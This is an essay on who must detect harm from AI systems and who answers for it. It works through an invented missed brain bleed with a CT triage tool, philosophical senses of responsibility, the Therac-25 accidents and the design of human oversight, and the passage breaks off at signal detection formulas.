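# Oversight as accountability: who must detect harm from an AI system, and what its authors owe for its effects

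## Responsibility, accountability, liability and oversight

AI systems score job applicants, predict the paths of aircraft and detect bleeding on brain scans, and their errors can harm people. Engineers, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers disagree about who should notice the harm and who should answer for it. Two claims recur in this debate. The first is that nobody should run a system that can do harm until someone has specified how people will detect the harm and named the person who must detect it. The second is that the people who build and release an automated system are responsible for what it does after release. The claims are connected because nobody can answer for a harm that nobody noticed, and a person assigned to detect harm may be blamed for missing it.

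People often use the words responsibility, accountability, liability and oversight interchangeably. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) argues that this lets people get out of trouble by switching from one meaning to another, and lets organisations scapegoat employees for failing at duties that nobody had clearly described.

### One missed bleed

Imagine a hospital that runs an AI tool on CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspicious regions, gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage (bleeding, here inside the skull) and moves high-scoring scans up the queue. One night it gives a low score to a scan that does show a bleed. The scan waits four hours. The radiologist who finally opens it is behind on her quota, sees no flag, looks quickly and reports the scan as normal. The patient ends up with permanent brain damage. The family could reasonably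 want an answer from any of five people:

- The developer trained the model, mostly on images from one make of scanner, and chose the score above which the tool raises a flag.
- The vendor sold the tool and vouched for its accuracy.
- The hospital manager bought it, and also set the target for how fast radiologists must report.
- The radiologist read the scan and signed the report.
- The clinical safety officer had the job of watching for drift (a fall in accuracy as patients, scanners or software change) and skipped the last monthly review, just after the hospital had replaced its scanners.

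The story is invented but plausible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses head CT as a worked example. It lists, among the known failings of such tools, weaker performance on unfamiliar scanners and false reassurance when users trust the tool's ordering of the queue.

### Four senses of "responsible"

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart uses a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship to distinguish four senses of responsibility: role, causal, liability and capacity. The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* quotes part of the story. The captain insists that the winter storms were responsible for the loss. A criminal court finds him responsible for his negligence, a civil court holds him responsible for the lost lives and property, and Hart's narrator adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths.

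Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position, which apply even when nothing goes wrong. The radiologist's duty is to read scans accurately, and the safety officer's is to watch for drift. The developer's duties plausibly include testing the model on the scanners that customers own.

Causal responsibility only means having been a cause. Porter and colleagues suggest a generous test for it, which legal theorists call NESS. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. In the hospital, the low score, the long wait and the hurried reading make up such a set, because without any one of them the other two would not guarantee the injury. The developer passes the test because of the score, the manager because of the hurry, and the vendor because of the sale. The safety officer passes if the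 skipped review would have led the hospital to suspend the tool. So all five pass, as do the tool itself and the new scanner. Passing the test makes someone a candidate for blame but does not establish that they deserve it. Readers easily confuse the two, and Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that tells investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether because readers take it to imply blame. They object, sensibly, that investigators need to talk about causes to find out what happened.

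For Hart, liability responsibility means being open to legal or moral sanction. "Liability" alone usually means something narrower, a legal duty to pay for or repair harm. In common-law countries, this duty usually arises under the tort of negligence, where the injured person must show that someone owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Other rules can make a morally blameless party liable because they don't require personal fault. Under vicarious liability, the hospital can owe compensation for its radiologist's negligence even if it hired, trained and supervised her well. Strict product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect without proof of carelessness.

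Capacity responsibility is the possession of ordinary powers of understanding, reasoning and self-control. All five people have it. The tool lacks it on the standard view, which Porter and colleagues adopt and a few philosophers reject. On that view, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. If the hospital's press office announces that "the AI was responsible", the statement is true only in the causal sense.

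There are other lists besides Hart's. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts and uses the relations between them to diagnose common disputes. Porter and colleagues take the capacity of human actors for granted and list moral responsibility separately.

A second distinction, which applies across these lists, is between backward-looking responsibility, meaning fault for something that has happened, and forward-looking responsibility, meaning a duty to do something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the forward-looking sense with a doctor who is responsible for prescribing the right drug and a patient who is responsible for taking it correctly. Naming an overseer assigns responsibility in this sense. The claim about builders involves both senses, since it implies that they have duties after release and can also be blamed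 for what has already happened.

### When blame is fair

A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts share, and computers make each one harder to apply. The person must have contributed causally to the outcome, with some control over it, must have known or been able to know what their action might lead to, and must have been free to act otherwise.

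Causation is hard to trace in software because many people work on it, often far from those it affects. The difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people each contributed to a harm is called the problem of many hands. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, too little testing, a bad interface, inflated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports, and thought it hard to blame any one person. Distance adds to the difficulty, since the developer of the CT tool may have set its threshold years earlier in another country and will probably never meet a patient whose scan fell just below it.

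Users lack knowledge because they see a system's output but little of what produced it. Judges in several US states have used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the method was a trade secret. People also tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the plane for a military aircraft. Two nearby warships had identified the airliner correctly but did not challenge the *Vincennes*, because their captains assumed that its advanced Aegis defence system had given its crew information they lacked.

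But ignorance excuses people only for harm they could not reasonably have foreseen, and what is foreseeable changes as a field gains experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm (a program that copies itself), which spread much faster than he had expected. Whether he was negligent was an open question then, but a programmer who offered the same excuse now would get no sympathy. The CT developer is closer to the present-day programmer, since trouble on unfamiliar scanners is a documented weakness of such tools. The harder cases involve systems whose behaviour not even their makers could have predicted. Some philosophers think these cases open a responsibility gap, where no human seems to meet the conditions for responsibility for a harm.

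Freedom is probably the most important condition, and among the most contested, because it raises old arguments about free will. In workplaces the problem is more ordinary. Nobody forced the radiologist to look quickly, but she had a quota, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output rather than questioning it. In extreme cases, the person has no real choice. Porter and colleagues call it unfeasible to expect someone to take back control of an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds, and on their account imposing that duty would be unfair. The radiologist's case is less clear because she could have taken another minute, though it would have counted against her. The pressure therefore seems to reduce her blame without removing it. It also draws attention to the manager, who was under no such pressure when setting the target.

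On Porter and colleagues' account, an outcome is attributable to a person who meets all three conditions, so others may fairly ask why that person acted as they did. The person is blameworthy only if they also fell short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care. A radiologist who read a scan with full attention and missed a bleed that most of her peers would also have missed owes the patient's family an explanation, but she may not deserve their anger.

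### Answering to someone

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional tribunal. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to that particular forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's definition requires all of these elements.

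Bovens's definition excludes much that is called accountability. A vendor that publishes accuracy figures on its website is being transparent, which helps a forum, but nobody in particular is questioning the vendor or judging its replies. Consulting patients before buying the tool is participation rather than accountability. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, although much of the reason for wanting it is that people who expect to explain themselves later often behave differently beforehand. He also insists on "may" in the last clause, because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely passing on information. The forum need not impose consequences or even have the power to do so itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress.

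In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is what people mean when they praise an organisation's behaviour by calling it accountable. A vendor can have this virtue without answering to any forum, and a regulator can closely question a vendor that is thoroughly irresponsible.

Blame and accountability can also each occur without the other. Suppose the hospital reviews the missed bleed. The radiologist has to explain her reading to a panel of senior colleagues, who question her and can refer her to a disciplinary tribunal. They look at the scan, find that the bleed was faint and the reporting target unreasonable, and clear her. She has been held fully accountable without being blamed. Now suppose the local newspaper identifies the developer, who has since left the company, and readers decide that he is a menace.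 He gets plenty of blame, perhaps deservedly, but he is not accountable to anyone, because no court, employer or professional body ever questions him.

A liability settlement may also compensate a family well without giving them much account of why the harm happened. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the company settled her family's civil case out of court, so no civil trial tested its explanation. Prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable and charged only the safety driver.

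Bovens was writing about European public bodies, where some forum can usually be found. He complains that officials often face too many, each with its own criteria. For a medical AI tool, the forums mostly oversee the clinicians who use it. The radiologist answers to her employer, her profession and possibly a court. The developer answers to an employer and perhaps, through the vendor, to a regulator of medical devices. The patient's family may have no way to question the developer except by suing.

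### Authors and deployers

It helps to sort the five people by their relation to the tool. An author is a person or organisation that designs, trains or releases a system. The nearest term in the EU's AI Act, the Union's main law on the subject, is "provider". A deployer is a person or organisation that puts a system to use in its own work. The developer and the vendor are authors. The hospital is the deployer, and the manager, the radiologist and the safety officer all act within it. (Philosophers also speak of the author of an *act*, meaning the person to whom it is attributable. In that sense the radiologist is the author of her report, though she is not an author of the tool.)

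The division of responsibility reflects who controlled what. Porter and colleagues note that a person can be responsible for acting on an AI system's reading of an image without being responsible for the threshold at which the model classifies images as worrying. The author is responsible for that threshold, while the deployer is responsible for the decision to rely on the result and the conditions under which staff do so. In practice, the division is less clear. If the hospital retrains the model on its own scans, it has taken on part of the author's work, and plausibly part of what an author owes.

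### What counts as oversight

Laws and guidelines call for human oversight of AI more often than they explain it. Twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law worked on a definition at a seminar in Germany in 2025. Gaube and colleagues published the resulting definition, which has five elements.

Oversight is *deliberate*: an organisation has assigned someone to it, trained them and given them a place in its structure. Someone who notices a problem by chance is useful but is not overseeing the system. Oversight is often *distributed* across several people, levels or organisations. Overseers *monitor* the system by comparing its behaviour with a benchmark such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. They *intervene* when it falls short, by correcting an output, halting the process, escalating the case or having the model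 retrained. Oversight is *effective* to the extent that it makes harm rarer and less severe, though ineffective oversight still counts as oversight.

Standards for effective oversight vary in how much they demand. At a minimum, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Under a stricter standard, the human must also catch wrong outputs and override them. Under the strictest, the human must correct errors and leave good outputs unchanged, to the point where human and machine together do better than either would alone.

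The first of the two claims requires a named overseer, meaning a person or office designated in advance to monitor the system, with authority to intervene. Oversight requires both monitoring and the ability to intervene. An analyst at the hospital who charts the tool's flag rate every week, but cannot suspend the tool and has nobody to call, is only observing it. An IT technician who could switch the tool off in a minute is not overseeing it either if they never see what it produces.

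Overseers also work on different timescales. A radiologist who overrides a wrong score protects the current patient. Senior radiologists and safety staff review weekly or monthly figures. That is too late to help that patient, but they can see patterns that no single reading reveals and protect future patients. Regulators and compliance officers rely on even slower signals, such as audits and reports of serious incidents, and regulators can withdraw a tool's approval.

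The boundary between overseeing a tool and simply using it is harder to draw. Gaube and colleagues put work done with the AI in a "task layer" and oversight of it in a separate "oversight layer", but they describe these as roles, so one person can fill both. The radiologist is in the task layer when she diagnoses a patient with the tool's help, and she is overseeing when she catches a wrong score, overrides it and reports the pattern to the safety team. But the framework's CT example is inconsistent about who oversees. A short version assigns oversight to a senior radiologist and clinical safety officers, while the full version makes the reporting radiologists the real-time overseers. An air-traffic example goes further and treats each decision to accept or override the AI's suggestion as an act of oversight.

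A hospital could misuse that latitude by declaring that its radiologists oversee the tool while changing nothing about their workday. The requirement that oversight be deliberate should prevent this, because it demands explicit assignment and training. Whether the assignment is fair depends on the time, information and authority that come with it. Adding more overseers does not by itself solve the problem. When the researchers examined a hiring system with two formally designated overseers, they wrote down each one's role and the thresholds for acting, and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

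## The argument for a specified detector and a named overseer

Anyone who says a harmful system needs an overseer has to explain why good engineering isn't enough, and why someone must choose the overseer in advance instead of trusting whoever happens to be nearby. The argument below is an attempt to explain both. It is an original reconstruction, because the writers who hold its premises do not combine them in this form.

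1. A system able to do harm will sometimes do harm, however well people design it.
2. Nobody can stop, repair or answer for a harm that nobody notices.
3. People do not notice harm reliably unless someone has specified how they are to notice it.
4. A duty that falls on everyone tends to be done by no one, so someone must assign it.
5. Therefore, nobody should run such a system without a specified detection mechanism and a named overseer.

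A detection mechanism here means a specified way of noticing harm: who observes what, how often, what level triggers action and whom they then tell.

The first premise comes from safety engineering. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) argue that virtually all complex software will misbehave under some conditions, so fixing one bug never makes a system safe. Proving that the code meets its specification wouldn't make it safe either, because they think most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as those that leave out a situation nobody thought of.

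The second premise draws partly on the conditions for blame. If ignorance can excuse people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, then an organisation that never looks for harm always has an excuse. In support of the third, Leveson and Turner argue that operators cannot be expected to verify that software is working correctly unless they have a way to detect errors. Gaube and colleagues support the fourth by requiring that oversight be deliberate.

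Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises describe how harm and attention work, while the conclusion is about what people ought to do. The argument also needs a moral assumption, roughly that it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without first arranging to notice it. Few people would reject that assumption for a radiation machine, but it is much less obvious for a system whose worst mistakes are trivial.

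### What the Therac-25's operators saw

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned Canadian company, installed eleven Therac-25s in Canadian and American clinics. The machine treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays required an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment, with a metal target and a filter in its path. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could severely burn a patient in under a second.

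An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL left much of that work to software. Its safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors, on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL was in effect assuming that the first premise was false. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10<sup>-11</sup>, a figure for which Leveson and Turner found no justification.

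The operator sat outside the shielded treatment room and relied on a screen. When something went wrong, the screen often showed the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. Most malfunctions were harmless. A therapist at one clinic reported about forty on some days, all apparently for doses that were too low. If the machine merely paused, the operator could resume by pressing one key, up to five times in a row. One operator testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

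At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was standard procedure, and got the same result until the machine had paused five times and locked itself. A hospital technician found nothing wrong. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. (A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment was about 200.)

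In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, saw "Malfunction 54" on her screen and a reading of 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she didn't know that her patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door. He died of complications five months later.

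The unspread beam delivered a dose so high that it saturated the chambers measuring radiation, which made them give low readings. These operators read their screens and did what they had learned to do, so it would be unfair to call them inattentive. They had no working means of noticing an overdose. This supports the third premise but also complicates it, because the dose monitor that failed was exactly the sort of specified signal the premise recommends.

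### What the hospitals reported and what AECL did

The earliest known accident happened at the Kennestone centre in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The patient told the technician she had been burned, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, telephoned AECL to ask whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Engineers called back three days later and said it could not. American rules then required manufacturers and importers to report serious injuries, but did not require hospitals to report anything. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not learn of the accident until the following year.

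AECL later told the FDA that nobody had reported the incident to it before it received the patient's lawsuit in March 1986, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". According to an internal FDA memo, the company had official notice of the suit in November 1985. FDA investigators also said that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents.

AECL investigated the Hamilton overdose. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, and redesigned that part of the machine. AECL then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by a factor of at least 100,000, while admitting to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. When it wrote to American users asking them to check the machine's alignment, it didn't mention that a patient had been hurt. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to have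 the machine shut down completely after certain dose faults, but AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

These assurances influenced the staff at the next hospital, in Yakima, Washington. In December 1985, a woman treated there developed red stripes on her hip. The staff looked hard for a cause, and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. They wrote to AECL, which replied with two pages of reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the stripes and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff recorded the cause as unknown. The hospital's physicist later explained that they had not believed a malfunction was possible after an improvement of five orders of magnitude.

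AECL engineers also visited Tyler after the March accident. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they told him they knew of no other overexposures and suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found no such fault, so the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed another patient, who died within three weeks.

People noticed all of these injuries, some of them within minutes, but did not recognise that the machine had caused them. The second premise must therefore count a harm as noticed only when someone recognises that the system caused it. The first Yakima case supports this stricter version well. The staff reopened the case in February 1987, after another patient at the same hospital had been overdosed, and found that the woman had a chronic ulcer, dead tissue under the skin and constant pain. Surgeons repaired the damage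 only then.

Noticing a harm doesn't ensure that anyone answers for it. In one of the lawsuits, lawyers could not find out from AECL who had written the software or what training he had, and the parties settled before anyone could question him under oath. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later retelling, adds that there was never an official investigation, which is why so little is known about how the company developed the program.

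The lack of a follow-up mechanism supports the fourth premise. Three puzzling injuries (a burned shoulder in Georgia, a burned hip in Ontario and a striped hip in Washington) were alarming when taken together, but nobody had the job of comparing them. AECL did have a Hazards Committee, to which it said it had referred the Yakima letter "as is normal practice". Whatever the committee did with the letter, AECL was still telling Tyler a month later that it knew of no accidents. Naming an overseer accomplishes little if the overseer has no definite duty to act on the reports it receives.

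There is also evidence on the other side. Hager and the operator worked out that the Tyler overdose occurred when someone corrected the treatment mode on the screen and finished editing within about eight seconds, which only a practised typist would do. AECL could not reproduce the error until Hager explained that the editing had to be done quickly. Nothing in Leveson and Turner's account suggests that anyone had assigned him to look for software bugs. So a duty left to everyone is sometimes done, and the premise is defensible only because of the word "tends". But a second patient was fatally injured before Hager had enough information to find the fault, and relying on diligence like his is a poor plan for the other ten machines.

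### Harms that nobody thought to specify

The dose monitor's failure is a serious objection to the third premise. To specify a signal, someone must imagine the harm, and the worst harms may be ones that nobody imagined. AECL's engineers had not allowed for a beam too intense for the chambers to measure. A specified signal can even make matters worse. With no reading, the Tyler operator might have gone to check on her patient before trying again.

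Defenders can reply that the mechanism should include an open complaints channel where anyone affected can report a harm that fits no category. The Therac-25 accidents are strong evidence for this. Leveson and Turner conclude that the patients' reactions were the only real indication of how serious the problems were. Patients described heat, shocks and a sound like frying eggs without needing a theory of what had gone wrong.

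A channel for complaints is of little use, though, if the person receiving them has already decided they must be mistaken. The Kennestone technician heard a correct report of a radiation burn moments after it happened and dismissed it. Complaints also have to reach other users. When owners of the machine formed a user group in 1986, they all complained that they received too little information, and AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours. Leveson and Turner describe a US Air Force rule that requires contractors who build space systems to give users a record of accidents and corrections, updated for the life of the system. They consider the full programme impractical for commercial products but suggest that governments could require something similar of all manufacturers, which might also weaken the competitive reasons for keeping quiet.

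Some victims cannot complain because they don't know that anything has happened to them. In the hiring system that Gaube and colleagues examine, software transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's suitability. Poor audio combined with a non-native accent makes the transcription worse, which can lower the score. The applicant sees only a rejection, which most applicants receive. An open channel for complaints would probably catch very little of this harm. To detect it, someone has to decide beforehand to compare scores across groups of applicants. Complaints and specified signals therefore each catch harms that the other misses, and the third premise still holds if "specified" includes the channel for unexpected faults as well as the list of expected ones.

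### When two overseers wait for each other

Assigning the duty to more than one person can bring back the problem that assignment was supposed to solve, because each person does less when others could act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In the same hiring case, a hiring manager checks the audio quality and transcription errors for individual applicants, a technician watches the system's aggregate performance, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems are matters of fairness. Suppose applicants with a certain accent start to receive slightly lower scores. The manager, who is short of time, could assume that a real pattern would show up on the technician's dashboard, and the technician could assume that the manager would mention a real problem. Each of them has some authority to intervene, but the instructions leave the decision to their discretion.

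This risk is not firmly established, because Gaube and colleagues did not observe two overseers failing to act. They list a similar risk for air traffic control, where the division of duties between a controller and a supervisor may be unclear. Both examples are plausible, but neither shows how often diffusion of responsibility happens or how much harm it causes.

The risk counts against assigning the duty vaguely, but not against assigning it at all, since leaving it unassigned would invite the same waiting among more people. A better version of the fourth premise would require one identifiable person or office for each kind of harm to act when the signal arrives, whoever else may be watching. In the hiring case, the technician could be required to suspend scoring when the gap between groups passes a set size, without waiting for the manager to agree. Others could still raise the alarm,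 but the technician would have to act whether or not they did.

Whether that person would simply become a scapegoat is a separate matter.

### Does the argument prove too much?

A spell-checker can do harm by changing the name of a drug in a doctor's letter or turning a surname into an insult. If every system able to harm needs a specified detection mechanism and a named overseer, it seems nobody should run a spell-checker without them, which is absurd.

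The term "named overseer" would cover any user of any product if the requirement could be met as easily as one response suggests. That response accepts the conclusion and says the requirement is already met, because the writer sees the corrected text before sending it and the software's maker has a form for reporting bugs.

The argument is better if it explicitly covers only serious harm, as the missing moral premise already suggested. The burden of oversight should be proportionate to what could go wrong. The EU's AI Act follows this principle by requiring human oversight for "high-risk" systems. Leveson and Turner also warn that overly strict standards can inhibit progress and shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the government. A company may also do less for safety once it feels that following the standard has fulfilled its duties. A firm that has appointed an overseer for every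 trivial tool could easily come to regard oversight as paperwork.

Proportionality is difficult to apply because people must estimate the harm before they have a reliable way of detecting it. After the Hamilton accident, the FDA classed AECL's recall as Class II, the category for products whose likely effects are temporary or reversible, or that are unlikely to cause serious harm. The patient in that accident died of her cancer, but had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement. In May 1987, after all six known overdoses, the FDA moved the machine to Class I, the category for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. A rule that scales oversight to recorded harm will require the least oversight for systems whose harms nobody records.

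The sensible measure is therefore the worst harm the system could plausibly do, in the setting where people use it, if its safeguards failed. Leveson and Turner stress that safety is a property of the whole system in which software is used, and so is the need for oversight. A spell-checker in a word processor falls below any reasonable threshold for oversight. But if a hospital connects the same program to its prescription system, so that corrections reach the pharmacy before anyone reads them, the hospital should say who is checking the drug names.

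### Would an automatic monitor do?

The other challenge to the conclusion is that it asks for a person where a machine might serve better. Simulations of the March accident in Tyler suggested that the patient received his overdose in less than a second, too quickly for a human overseer to stop it. More generally, autonomous AI systems can act faster than human overseers can intervene, according to an article on AIhub.

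The eventual repair of the Therac-25 relied on automatic protection for this reason. The original software needed three consecutive high readings and took 300 milliseconds to cut the beam. AECL added a circuit, independent of the software, that halted the beam after a single high pulse. The circuit is plainly better than a person with a screen at stopping this kind of harm, and a defender of the argument should say so. The argument's premises do not require the detector to be human.

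But a monitor can fail, as the saturated chambers did, and someone has to find out when it does. Someone also has to find out why a working monitor keeps tripping. At a University of Chicago centre that trained students on a Therac-20, fuses and breakers had tripped ever since the machine arrived, sometimes three times in a week when a new class began. The protective circuits were working, and no patient was in danger. The centre's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the cause only after the Tyler accidents. He found that the way new students edited the screen triggered the same bug that had killed patients on the Therac-25. For years, the blown fuses had been evidence of a fault in software that AECL was reusing in the Therac-25 without the protective hardware. If someone had been responsible for explaining them, AECL might have learned of the bug before it installed any Therac-25, though that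 depends on when the centre acquired its machine and whether AECL would have listened.

A circuit also cannot explain itself to a patient's family or decide whether a clinic should stop treating people. The conclusion therefore holds in a modified form. An automatic monitor can do the detecting, and often should, as long as a named person or office receives its alarms and has to act on them. How useful the alarms are depends partly on how often the monitor catches real harm and how often it raises false alarms. Critics such as Ben Green, who favours oversight by institutions, doubt that individual overseers add much protection. Whether they do is an empirical question.

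### If nobody can detect the harm

The argument implies that a system should not run if nobody can detect the serious harm it might do, because nobody could then supply the detection mechanism that the conclusion requires. Defenders of the argument should accept this implication, and they mostly do.

Regulators came close to applying this rule in February 1987. A month earlier, the Therac-25 in Yakima had overdosed a patient because of a different bug. The software skipped a check of the turntable's position on every 256th pass through a routine, and the operator had pressed a button during one of those passes. The FDA already had AECL's plan for correcting the Tyler fault. An FDA division director wrote that his agency could not find all the ways the software might fail, and that, given the machine's history, he was not convinced it was free of other dangerous faults. The FDA told AECL to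 recommend that clinics stop using the machine for routine treatment. The Canadian government went further and required AECL either to tell users how to operate the machine safely or to tell them that they could not.

Stopping could also harm patients, because the machine treated cancer. The Tyler clinic had used it on more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. The FDA therefore made an exception for any patient whose need for treatment outweighed the risk, provided the clinic proceeded with extreme caution. Leveson and Turner say there is no simple answer to when a regulator should forbid a device that also saves lives, and that science and engineering alone cannot provide one. The exception seems right, and it shows that the rule against undetectable harm is a strong presumption that a large enough benefit to the person at risk can override. An exception would be harder to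 justify where one person benefits and another bears the risk, as when an employer saves time by using a hiring tool it cannot check.

It also matters who decides that a harm is detectable. AECL was confident throughout. J. A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute, whose report Leveson and Turner quote, proposed that an independent panel analyse the safety of any new type of accelerator before clinics in a jurisdiction used it. He noted that few hospital physicists had the time or resources to do a comprehensive assessment themselves.

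Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight of an AI system is not achievable. They suggest that real-time monitoring may be infeasible where many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need guardrails built in before deployment. These guardrails would meet the argument's demand by changing the system, much as AECL changed the Therac-25. AECL's final plan added a device that showed operators exactly where the turntable was, and hardware that kept the beam off if the turntable was out of position. It also replaced the numbered malfunction messages with clear ones. Ed Miller, the FDA official who reviewed the case, wrote that his agency could not be certain that all the software problems had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences if another one appeared.

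## What a detection mechanism has to specify

A hospital that makes someone responsible for detecting harm from an AI tool also has to specify what the job involves. If the instruction is only "Radiologists will monitor the tool", the radiologists won't know what to look for or when to raise the alarm. Before the tool starts running, the hospital needs to write down the harm it is looking for, the signal that would show it, the threshold at which someone must act, how often someone checks, whom they tell, and what they may then do.

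Each harm needs its own answers. The table gives invented ones for two ways in which the hospital's CT tool could hurt people.

| | A wrong score on one scan | A slow loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A bleed goes untreated because the tool scored the scan low | The tool misses more bleeds than it did when the hospital bought it |
| Signal | The radiologist sees a bleed on a low-scored scan | Low-scored bleeds, counted from radiologists' reports and from patients who come back |
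| Threshold | One scan | Two in a month |
| Frequency | Every scan, as it is read | Monthly, and after any change of scanner or software |
| Person told | The treating doctor at once, the safety officer that day | The safety officer, then the vendor |
| Permitted response | Override the score | Suspend the tool until someone explains the misses |

A detection mechanism has to specify the harm first, because the choice of signal depends on it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers and identify possible errors. Participants often went through the answers one at a time, with about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for something in particular, such as points the AI had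 awarded unjustly, and they wanted a clearer account of their role. These were design workshops, so they are better evidence of what overseers want than of how many errors overseers catch.

The threshold has to be set before the figures come in, because afterwards people can explain away almost any figure. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend whatever oversight it had as the best possible.

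How often to check for harm depends on how quickly the harm occurs. In Gaube and colleagues' example of automated insulin delivery, patients check their glucose readings and the pump's doses several times an hour, while clinicians review the overall figures every quarter. Scheduled reviews aren't enough on their own. Their head-CT example adds reviews after incidents, sudden changes in performance and system updates. The safety officer in the imaginary hospital skipped a monthly review just after the scanners changed. If new scanners had automatically triggered a review, skipping it would have been much harder to excuse.

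The CT example is weakest on thresholds. It lists many signals that safety staff could watch, including clusters of overrides and the number of IT tickets, but gives no level at which any of them should prompt action. It also leaves each radiologist to decide whether to accept an output, yet lists ambiguity about when to intervene as a risk. Some discretion is unavoidable when a doctor reads a single scan, but it is harder to justify for monthly totals, where the hospital can set a numerical threshold.

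### Having the information, noticing it and understanding it

Gaube and colleagues give three preconditions for successful monitoring. The relevant information must be available to the overseer, who must detect it and interpret it correctly.

Information can be unavailable because it is hidden, scattered across systems or late. The imaginary patient's scan showed the bleed from the start, but it waited four hours in a queue that the tool had sorted. A subtler failure occurs when a scan never reaches the AI server and so is never flagged. Unless the display distinguishes "not analysed" from "nothing found", the radiologist may assume that the tool checked the scan and found nothing.

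Detection fails when the information is on the screen and nobody notices it. The radiologist who looked quickly at the scan had all the information she needed. Poor layout, too little time and a long run of false alerts make people more likely to miss what is in front of them.

Interpretation fails when someone notices the information and draws the wrong conclusion. A radiologist might see a bright patch, remember that calcium deposits can look similar, and accept the low score. The Kennestone technician who dismissed a Therac-25 patient's burn made this kind of mistake.

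The remedy depends on which precondition failed. Training might have helped the technician at Kennestone, but it would not have helped the operator at Tyler, who needed a working dose monitor and a view of her patient.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Even an overseer with good information will make mistakes in both directions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing them with signal detection theory, a standard way of measuring how well people distinguish a signal from noise. The signal here is an error by the AI system, which for these authors includes unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. If a reviewer raises an alarm about a harmful output, that is a hit, and if the reviewer lets it through, a miss. An alarm about a harmless output is a false alarm, and letting a harmless output through is a correct rejection. (The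 CT tool is itself a detector, of bleeds, so its hits and misses have to be kept apart from those of the people watching it.)

The hit rate *H* is the share of harmful outputs the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless outputs the reviewer objects to. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who objected to everything would have a perfect hit rate.

The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some strength of evidence that something is wrong. For harmless outputs, this strength varies around a low average, and for harmful ones it varies around a higher average. In the simplest version both follow bell curves of the same width, which overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence passes a certain point. Two quantities then describe the reviewer's performance:

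*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

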